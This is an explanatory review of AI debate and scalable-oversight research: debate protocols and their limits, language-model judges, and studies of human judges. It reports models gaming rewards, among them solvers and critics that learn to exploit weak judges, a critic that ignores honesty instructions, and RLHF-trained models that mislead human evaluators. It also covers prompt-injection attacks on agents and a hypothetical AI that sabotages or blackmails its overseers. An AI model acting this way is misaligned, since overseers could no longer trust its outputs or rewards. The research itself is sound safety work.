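Bob must also be able to use whatever Alice knows. This assumption is reasonable if the two are copies of one model and Bob can see what Alice sees, but it fails if Alice is a much stronger model, because she might know where the flaw is while Bob can only guess.

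### Stable and unstable arguments

An honest Alice has a different problem, because a dishonest Bob can try to deny a true claim by being slightly wrong about many subclaims. If she picks one, he loses little because his error there is small.

How much he can achieve depends on how the subclaims support the main claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from social science. Alice has to defend a statistical assumption, which counts as justified if most published papers on the subject support it. Each subclaim states that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

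Suppose 66 of 99 papers support it. To reverse the majority vote, at least 17 of those 66 must be marked false at the same time. If Bob wants this to happen with probability P, his errors on the 66 papers must add up to at least 17P. If he is off by at most one percentage point on each paper, his errors add up to at most 0.66, so P is at most 0.66/17, or about 3.9 per cent.

If only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false mark is enough to overturn the majority. Bob can then make the vote fail half the time with the same small errors. If the argument needs all 99 papers to be right, he can make it fail 99 per cent of the time.

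| Papers that support the claim | Papers needed | Largest error on the main claim if Bob is off by one point on each paper |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 50 | 3.9 points |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 50 points |
| 99 of 99 | 99 | 99 points |

Rho (ρ) is the ratio of the error on the main claim to the error on each subclaim. It is about 4 in the first row, 50 in the second and 99 in the third. An argument is stable if ρ is small at every level. In the first version of the protocol, the error on the main claim had to be smaller than the error on the subclaims. This definition had led to a mistake in the main theorem, and in July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised it to let the error grow by a factor of up to ρ.

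They argued that it is natural to ask for stability when the evidence is fuzzy. Scientists who combine many studies often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, and they distrust a conclusion that depends on a single study.

### What the theorem guarantees

Under the revised theorem, an honest Alice who always answers correctly can earn an average of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

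in a debate with d rounds, whatever Bob does. She must have a stable argument and know the right answer to every subclaim in it. Her guarantee comes from the growing weights. If Bob lies, he must either return to the truth in some later round, which makes his probabilities inconsistent, or keep lying until the human judge contradicts him. In both cases Alice gains more than she had lost in all the earlier rounds.

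If Alice sometimes lies, a suitable Bob can limit her average reward to roughly c/ρᵈ⁺¹, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. With three rounds and ρ = 4, an Alice who is always right receives at least 1/256 (about 0.0039). One who is right 80 per cent of the time receives at most about 0.0031, plus a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. This advantage for correct answers is small, so training would need many debates to detect it.

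The guarantee is that lying gives no advantage on average over the whole range of questions, so a liar may still win particular debates. It assumes that Bob responds to Alice's strategy about as well as he can, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The number of estimates Bob must make limits how many subclaims Alice may use. In the proof, he gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 papers have about 6 × 10²⁹. A vote among nine papers, eight of which agree, would be manageable and still stable, with a ρ of 2. The first row of the table illustrates stability well, but the proof does not give a practical Bob for it.

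### Which half of the problem remains

Complexity theorists call a protocol sound if false claims don't win, and complete if true claims can win. Soundness alone is not enough, because a protocol whose judge rejects every claim is sound but useless.

Prover-estimator debate is sound, in the average sense, even when Alice's argument is unstable, but it is complete only when she has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety.

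In the online discussion of the protocol, Barnes, who had discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments, said she was very impressed by the technical work but didn't think people should change their minds much about whether such arguments were a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Another participant asked why, and thought that if obfuscation now threatened only completeness, most people who knew about the problem should see the result as significant. The participant also asked whether she was worried that the proof only showed that a good Bob exists.

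Barnes replied that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. The question in 2020 had been how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. She and Christiano had never denied that a judge could achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved their original examples.

Her objection fits the long honest arguments in the physics debates of 2020. If an argument has 30 claims that must all be true, a dishonest Bob can give each one a probability of about 97 per cent and still deny the conclusion. In that case, the protocol doesn't assure an honest expert of winning. Still, the 2025 result doesn't depend on anyone recognising that an argument is obfuscated, so it was more than a rule to ignore suspicious arguments. Alice can use any argument, but the payoffs discourage her from using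 it to defend a lie.

Barnes hoped for a protocol that would also accept some long, unstable arguments. Debaters sometimes have a quick way to tell whether a step is right, as they do with the proof behind the primality test. A protocol that could identify such cases would increase the number of honest arguments people could trust. She noted that it would still leave out anything a model knows but can't support with an argument people understand.

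### How common are stable arguments?

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use debate only for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

Arguments outside mathematics can also be unstable. One participant in the discussion gave the example of whether the largest person in the world is a man. The answer is probably yes if a randomly chosen man is slightly more likely than not to be larger than a randomly chosen woman, and probably no if he is slightly less likely than not to be, so a tiny change in that estimate can reverse the conclusion.

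An unstable argument can become stable if each claim has enough independent pieces of evidence, because a majority vote among them tolerates a few mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this idea from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. It needs the same independence as Christiano's 2016 vote, but their protocol doesn't check for it. If Alice uses votes to make her argument stable, errors shared across the evidence could make a false claim look well supported, so safety also depends on independence.

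A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, argues that a prover could supply related evidence that looks exactly like independent evidence. Its author doesn't work on debate and asked specialists to check the argument, so the post is weak evidence of a specific flaw. But the general problem is real. For example, ten newspaper reports may all repeat one press release, and a judge who sees them one at a time may not notice.

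Nobody knows how often the questions people care about have stable arguments. A participant in the 2025 discussion proposed testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the proof, but the judge would not. Since theorem X may have several correct proofs, the debaters would have to argue about which one an author would find natural, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence of this.

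### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

In October 2026, Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol that does not use Bob's estimates. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her argument to mistakes. If ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument.

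Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers support her assumption, but most do not. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them at random from the two-thirds she says support her.

His chance of following the lie through all five rounds is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of exposing it at least once. Checking every final step of the argument instead would take about 9.5 billion judgements (99⁵).

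This protocol removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob's strategy doesn't have to be tailored to Alice's. However, the protocol handles unstable arguments no better, and an honest Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate had done. Their result applies directly to the 1,024-step obfuscated argument from 2020. Each claim rests on two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2, and after ten rounds of splitting ρᵈ is 1,024. To be right at least three times in four, whether the claim is true or false, the judge and an honest Bob must together check at least 512 of the final steps.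 Bob could do most of this checking by predicting people's answers, as in doubly-efficient debate, which would reduce the judge's work but not Bob's.

To get past this limit, a protocol would need some information besides people's answers. Other areas of complexity theory get it by examining a computation's inner workings, but nobody can examine human judgement that way. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, takes a related route and replaces the second debater with an interactive proof. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the computation can tolerate a small share of wrong answers, which is again a kind of stability, or if the answers follow a suitable algebraic pattern, which human judgements seem unlikely to do.

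In theory, researchers have solved the part of the 2020 problem in which a false claim wins because nobody can find its flaw. The solution assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly and that everyone accepts the rule for combining them. A true claim can win if it has a stable argument whose steps the AI can answer. The problem remains for honest arguments that are long and fragile, and the lower bound shows that better rules alone won't remove it.

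### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Hannah Guan and Charles Hou of Harvard tested whether models would learn the behaviour that the theory predicts. They trained a prover and an estimator that both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

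Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. In every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer. For a true claim, a probability of 70 per cent scores 0.09 and a probability of 20 per cent scores 0.64. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only once every five rounds, so that the estimator had time to adapt. They rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

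Guan and Hou report that debate consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. They conclude that an equilibrium that rewards honesty may exist even though training cannot reach it. This is a reasonable concern about the 2025 theorem, whose proof that a good estimator exists relies on a procedure nobody can run.

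But the experiment is a weak test of the protocol. The prover received at most 20 updates. The models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, which made some of its average scores look better than they were. The theory allows Bob considerably more computation than Alice, but here the two started as identical models. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on the correct answers to individual subclaims, while in the original protocol a person judges only the last one. They argue that the failure wasn't only due to scale, but results from models this small can't show whether that's right.

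The judge also had little need for debate, because Guan and Hou chose questions that anyone with basic reading skills could answer. The models acting as judge could have answered them directly. A test of obfuscation would need questions that the judge can't answer directly and that let a liar build an argument whose flaw is hidden from both debaters.

Training with a different form of debate has had better results, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports gains with a language model as the judge. No published work has yet shown that a trained estimator can defeat obfuscated arguments in prover-estimator debate, and the protocol of October 2026 exists only as theory.

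## Language models as judges, 2022 to 2026

Christiano's overseer was a person, or a model trained to imitate one. Developers have since found a more direct method, in which they write down how an AI system should behave and a language model judges the system's answers against that description.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early example. The researchers trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmful answers. Instead, people wrote a short list of principles, a "constitution", and an AI gave feedback based on it. The AI feedback replaced only part of the human feedback. The researchers wanted to test simple ways for AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and to save time by not having to collect new labels whenever the objective changed.

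Researchers call the general technique reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In the simplest version, a language model judges an answer, and that judgment becomes the reward.

Researchers also used language models in place of human judges in experiments. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this to study debates in which the judge knows less than the debaters. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Results on other tasks were mixed.

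By 2026, some researchers expected language models to replace human judges in training. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Zachary Kenton and their team at Google DeepMind explained why in the post that announced *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and people can't read that much quickly enough to supply rewards. The team's best guess is that each generation of models will supply rewards for training the next, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

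### Why the old worry might be moot

Much of what Christiano feared in 2016 was specific to people. A model doesn't get tired, and no one can threaten it outside the conversation. Its verdicts vary by chance, but developers can repeat the same judgment several times and average the results.

Wei Dai's objection that small inputs would waste people's unspoken knowledge is also much weaker for language models. A language model can learn from whole texts and apply what it learned to other whole texts, even if nobody can state it as a rule. A translation therefore doesn't have to be split into small steps and overseen by someone who knows no French.

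A model is also much easier to test. Writing Christiano's hundred million test questions would have taken ten people 50 years. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, reported paying about $3 to have an open model answer one question about each of some 50,000 transcripts. At that rate, a hundred million verdicts would cost about $6,000. If a commercial model also wrote the texts, as it did for the group, the total would be about $1 million.

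### Why it might only have moved

A model acting as a judge can make the same mistake every time. The DeepMind team suspects that a system trained strongly enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the flaws in that source unless something in the training prevents it. The result is judge hacking, in which the system learns to get the judge's approval without doing the task correctly.

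Even a test with a hundred million questions wouldn't rule this out. Someone has to know the right verdict on each question, and developers most want model judges for tasks where the right verdict is hard to know. The test would also miss the new kinds of answers a system produces as training pushes it towards whatever the judge overrates.

A model that learns from human text does not necessarily judge as people do. *Debatable Intelligence*, by Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, compared model and human judges on more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual people's judgements in some respects, but their overall judging behaviour differed substantially from that of people. Goel and colleagues found that a judge may also share errors with the system it is judging.

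### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests how serious the problem is in competition mathematics, where each question has a known answer. The researchers used these answers only to check the results, and the rewards came from the judge.

The experiment trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. On its own, the judge solved about 67 per cent of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the experiment the judge was weaker than the model it was judging.

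In the baseline, one player, Alice, writes a solution. The judge gives eight independent verdicts on whether her final answer is right, and her reward is the share in her favour. Her accuracy on the test problems rose to 72.6 per cent and then fell, while her reward kept rising. Averaging eight verdicts didn't prevent the judge's verdicts from becoming steadily less related to the truth.

In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who reads Alice's solution and writes a critique. The judge then reads both. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. When the researchers rewarded her for matching the known answers, which gives a rough upper limit, she reached 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore recovered

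(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the baseline and that limit.

In absolute terms, the gain was only two percentage points, based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the known answers. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is, because several attempts at one problem aren't independent. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall back with debate. Without known answers, developers couldn't tell when the baseline's accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop the run.

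The researchers also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. Alice learned to please the judge faster, and this skill carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because the judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to exploit could affect how a model behaves on many others.

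One failed alternative resembled meta-execution in its use of small steps. The researchers had Alice write her solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked below the baseline and later fell faster. The researchers think the format may have left the model with less capacity for the mathematics. This wasn't a test of meta-execution, because a single judge still read all the steps.

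### The critic also hacks the judge

Bob also had an incentive to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on the length of his critiques, he soon won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This stabilised the training, but an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. They think that, with current models and rules, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players.

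*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* doesn't require Bob to be honest. Its announcement compares him to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. Users will only see Alice's first answer, so Bob is allowed to lie if this makes her answers better. But one model learns both parts, and training it as Bob rewards it for misleading a judge.

One version of Bob's prompt instructed him to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. Another instructed him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both prompts, because he received more reward when the judge rejected Alice's solution, whether or not it was right. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end.

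Rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. People who write the rules for such a system therefore need to pay more attention to the scoring than to the players' instructions. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that had learned to misbehave in earlier training might be harder to correct.

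A critic can also recognise whether an answer is correct but fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the known answers to train Bob to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and he learned this reasonably well. But when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or too resistant to change. This difficulty in convincing the judge differs from the trouble Barnes had in 2020, when the honest debater couldn't find the flaw.

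More debate helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could probably no longer solve the problems itself. A single critique then gave less protection than it had with the normal judge. When Alice could also reply to the critique, her accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the normal judge and one critique. Early tests with the normal judge found no benefit from a reply.

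In July 2026 another group published a less reassuring result, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work. The group trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on mathematics problems with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as judge. The solutions became more accurate, and debate did better than rewarding a solver with no critic. But the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened, more slowly, when Qwen3-30B was the judge.

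So the answers can improve while the judging gets worse. A solver that is likely to lose most debates still does slightly better with a correct solution than with a wrong one. That may be enough to improve the answers on problems the model can already nearly solve, which most of these were. The July results also come from a single random seed, and the group limited the model to short responses, which made the problems harder.

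### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment studied a cheaper substitute called best-of-N, in which each player makes several attempts and uses the one the judge likes best. This puts some of the same pressure on the judge as training does. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique, then calculated what would happen if the players chose among them this way. The texts cost about $500 per question.

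The study used 28 questions, including programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the arguments and Qwen3.6-35B judged them.

On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest raised its ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique stopped this judge hacking, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the proofs, a critique also reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, selecting by the judge's ratings alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so there was no judge hacking to prevent.

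Longer debates might help only because they give the models more text to think in. To check this, the researchers let the solver think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs. In this study, longer debates lessened the problem of judge hacking where it occurred, except that a rebuttal did harm on the proofs.

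Using the critic's best attempt instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference. This could mean that a fixed critic is good enough, which would make training much simpler, but Arcadia Alignment considers the result inconclusive. In the DeepMind team's preliminary tests, however, a fixed critic at best matched the baseline, and the team concluded that the critic has to learn along with the solver.

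Both results may be right, because training can teach a model a trick that works on every question, while choosing among 50 solutions to one question can't. The Arcadia researchers name this as a limitation of their method, and the DeepMind experiment with fewer problems suggests such tricks matter. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough for choosing the best of 50 solutions, but not for a long training run.

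### When a judge benefits from a critic

Some judges do not benefit from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote the answers and the critiques, and the weaker one judged whether the answers were right. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the solver defends its answer and there is no critic.

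They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right answers and wrong ones. If 61 per cent of answers are right, a judge that approves everything is correct 61 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This helps in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

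Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairs met two conditions: the critic was better at recognising right answers than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked what the critic said. In these pairs, the judge had done its own checking in at least 78 per cent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. In one unsuccessful pair, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, this share fell from 67–82 per cent without a critic to 16–31 per cent with one, as the judge started to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them.

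These conditions suggest a capability threshold, below which a judge gains nothing from debate. Five pairs are too few to establish one, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and reported improvements in five of eight pairings. The gpt-oss pair gained on mathematics but not on programming, so any threshold would depend on the subject.

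However, the gpt-oss judge scored no better after a full debate (0.746) than when it saw only the solution (0.750). Debate beat consultancy because, in consultancy, the solver's defense of its answer lowered the judge's score to 0.682.

The June update also casts doubt on how much checking even the better judges do. In the stronger Qwen pair, one measure of the judge's accuracy fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, so this comparison exaggerates the critic's influence. But the researchers now think that much of the benefit comes from the critic's better judgement, which the judge often just approves.

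If so, the judge is only as trustworthy as the critic. Relying on the critic worked in these experiments because it could agree with the solver and nobody had trained it to win. One commenter objected that the setup was a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate. The researchers accepted the description and said they also wanted to test competitive debate under training. The DeepMind results suggest that a critic would become much less reliable if it were rewarded for winning.

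### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A judge that reads all the material is exposed to any attack it contains, a problem meta-execution was supposed to solve. Developers of AI agents, models that can use software tools on someone's behalf, have run into a similar problem called prompt injection. An email or web page may contain instructions from a stranger, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user.

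*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose planning model never has to read such text. Suppose a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague.

1. The planning model asks a tool to fetch the emails. Software stores them and shows the planner only a label.
2. The planner passes the label to a second, quarantined model, which reads the emails and writes a summary. The software stores this under another label.
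3. The planner tells the messaging tool to send whatever the second label stands for.

The labels serve the same purpose as Christiano's pointers. A stranger's email might still cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary, but that model has no tools, and the planner has already set the actions and the message's recipient.

The design's resemblance to meta-execution does not show that meta-execution influenced it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft say that Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern inspired their use of labels, and they also draw on older methods from computer security. Unlike meta-execution, their design protects only the planner and lets another model read the whole email.

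Some tasks can't be planned without knowing what a text contains. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email contains a meeting request, the plan depends on whether it does. The planner can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and receive only the answer. One answer has two possible values, far fewer than the hundred million inputs that Christiano felt fairly safe about. But 27 answers have more than a hundred million possible combinations, so the planner can't send many questions and stay below that number.

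Costa and colleagues tested their designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. They used GPT-4o and left out the restriction to short answers. Their fuller system, FIDES, could read the text behind a label or use a quarantined model, while the strict planner could do neither. They also tested planners with added software security checks that block an action if untrusted text could have influenced it in a forbidden way.

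| Planner | Successful injections | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 84% |
| Strict | 0 | 47% |
| FIDES, no security checks | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary, with security checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, with security checks | 0 | 50% |

The strict planner stopped every injection, but its task completion rate was about 38 percentage points lower than the ordinary planner's. FIDES with security checks completed only slightly more tasks than the strict planner. Part of the shortfall arose because GPT-4o often confused the labels or failed to use the quarantined model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the completion rate of FIDES without security checks was only about 6 points lower than an ordinary planner's.

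Even with a better model, the security checks would stop the agent from completing some tasks. In 44 per cent of the banking tasks, the right action depended on what a text contained. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. Wei Dai had made a similar point about translation.

Other researchers have continued with such designs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies agents that fix their whole plan before reading anything untrusted, and cites CaMeL, another system that keeps untrusted text away from the planner. In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner sees only the user's request and a list of tools, and software blocks any tool that isn't in the plan. If the agent uses an approved tool with unexpected details, a language model decides whether the user wanted this, so part of the protection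 again depends on a model's judgement. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that developers should measure how much an agent can do without asking its user for permission, as well as how many tasks it completes.

Such a design would do little for a judge used in training, because a judge has to read an answer to assess it, whereas an agent can forward an email without reading it. In a sense the judge is already quarantined, since it has no tools and returns only a verdict. But that verdict is the reward, so a model that can influence it can raise its own reward even though the judge has no tools.

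## Can human judges be protected? Evidence to 2026

Language models now do much of the judging, but people still write the rules, audit the results and supply the judgements that some of these models imitate. In 2016, Christiano thought people were secure enough to be a starting point for amplification, because other people can't reliably exploit them. He also expected a careful overseer who knew the obvious dangers to cope with almost any ordinary question. Both views are based on what human attackers can do, but an AI may be better at influencing people than any human.

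### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 online survey participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then talked for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

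The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them tried again after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

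| Persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13 to 14 points |

The figure for AI depends on which experiments the researchers pooled. In the first two experiments, no individual human did better than the AI's average.

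In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Conversations with more checkable claims changed people's minds more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

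### A changed mind is not a corrupted overseer

These results undermine the argument that people are secure because other people can't exploit them. But Christiano defined an attack as an input that makes an overseer stop behaving cooperatively, and the participants in these experiments had no cooperative task to abandon. Someone who hears dozens of claims about a policy and moves 13 points towards it may be responding sensibly. Nobody told the participants to expect manipulation or rewarded them for reaching a correct verdict.

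The effect was also far from certain in any one case, whereas an attack in Christiano's sense would work on every copy of the overseer. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the human groups.

Participants also didn't hear from an opponent. In a debate, an equally persuasive AI would argue the other side and could point out false claims. The experiments don't show whether this would be enough, but they suggest that judges will miss many falsehoods on their own.

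Some findings are less encouraging. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). The AI's persuasive effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later. But during training, a judge gives a verdict straight after reading, so the fading comes too late to change the reward.

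### Judges who were paid to be right

Two other studies come closer to an overseer's work, because participants had to find the correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with rewards meant to reflect human approval, and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

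| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues did not set out to train a misleading model, but they deliberately made the programming reward weak, to resemble the few simple tests that their judges tended to write.

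More time may not be enough to protect judges, though three minutes is too little for careful oversight. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions over several weeks, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4 and could check it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

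The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when those answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment with 192 participants, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75 per cent of the time, while people who discussed the questions with it were right 69 per cent.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model had outscored both the model alone and people without it. On factual questions, the participants may have answered what they knew and trusted the model for the rest. This strategy raises scores, but a judge who uses it will approve any mistake outside their own knowledge, and a more capable model will make a larger share of its mistakes there.

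Both studies used models that are now old, and Recchia and colleagues say one can learn little from their results about more elaborate methods, such as debates with several turns. The judges in both studies made mistakes, which is enough to spoil a training signal, but they were cooperative throughout, and nobody tried to turn them against their task.

### What a safety argument assumes about people

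Several people working on this problem have been at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (May 2025) shows what a developer would have to assume about human judges. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI that does research inside an AI company and runs in a data centre with no outside connection. The questions it is asked exclude value judgements, partly because people should be less biased about the rest.

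Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic errors. Because their judge is a model that imitates people, their argument needs limits on both people's systematic errors and the model's systematic departures from people's judgements.

Trial debates could provide evidence for the first limit. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, but elsewhere they can only check that the verdicts look reasonable and show no familiar bias. Buhl and colleagues concede that results from mathematics may not carry over, that people may have biases nobody has identified, and that it is hard to say how small the error has to be. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

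The argument doesn't require perfect judges, because the setting should tolerate some mistakes. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. It will take one harmful action on average, so sabotage that needs ten is very unlikely if the harmful actions occur independently. As with Christiano's vote of 2016, the calculation fails if the errors are correlated, and an AI that wanted to cause harm could make sure they were.

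In this argument, manipulating a judge is another source of systematic error. A second copy of the AI would talk to the company's researchers and could try to persuade or blackmail them. Buhl and colleagues propose monitoring those conversations but leave this danger for a separate argument to address.

The sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's 2025 research agenda. The alignment team is looking for proofs that a system will be honest in all but a small share of cases if training has enough resources, including high-quality human data. The team recognises that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, whereas a capable AI might choose where they occur.

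### Errors in unknown places

If nobody knows where judges go wrong, one option is to prepare for the worst. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions:

Pr(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody has to know which questions those are.

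He then changes the rules of debate. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may overrule the judge on any questions he likes, provided they make up no more than ε of μ. Alice wins only if her argument survives every choice Bob could make. If people are wrong on no more than ε of questions, Bob could overrule the judge on exactly those questions, so Alice can't win because of those errors alone. This holds when both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving was less sure what would happen with realistic limits.

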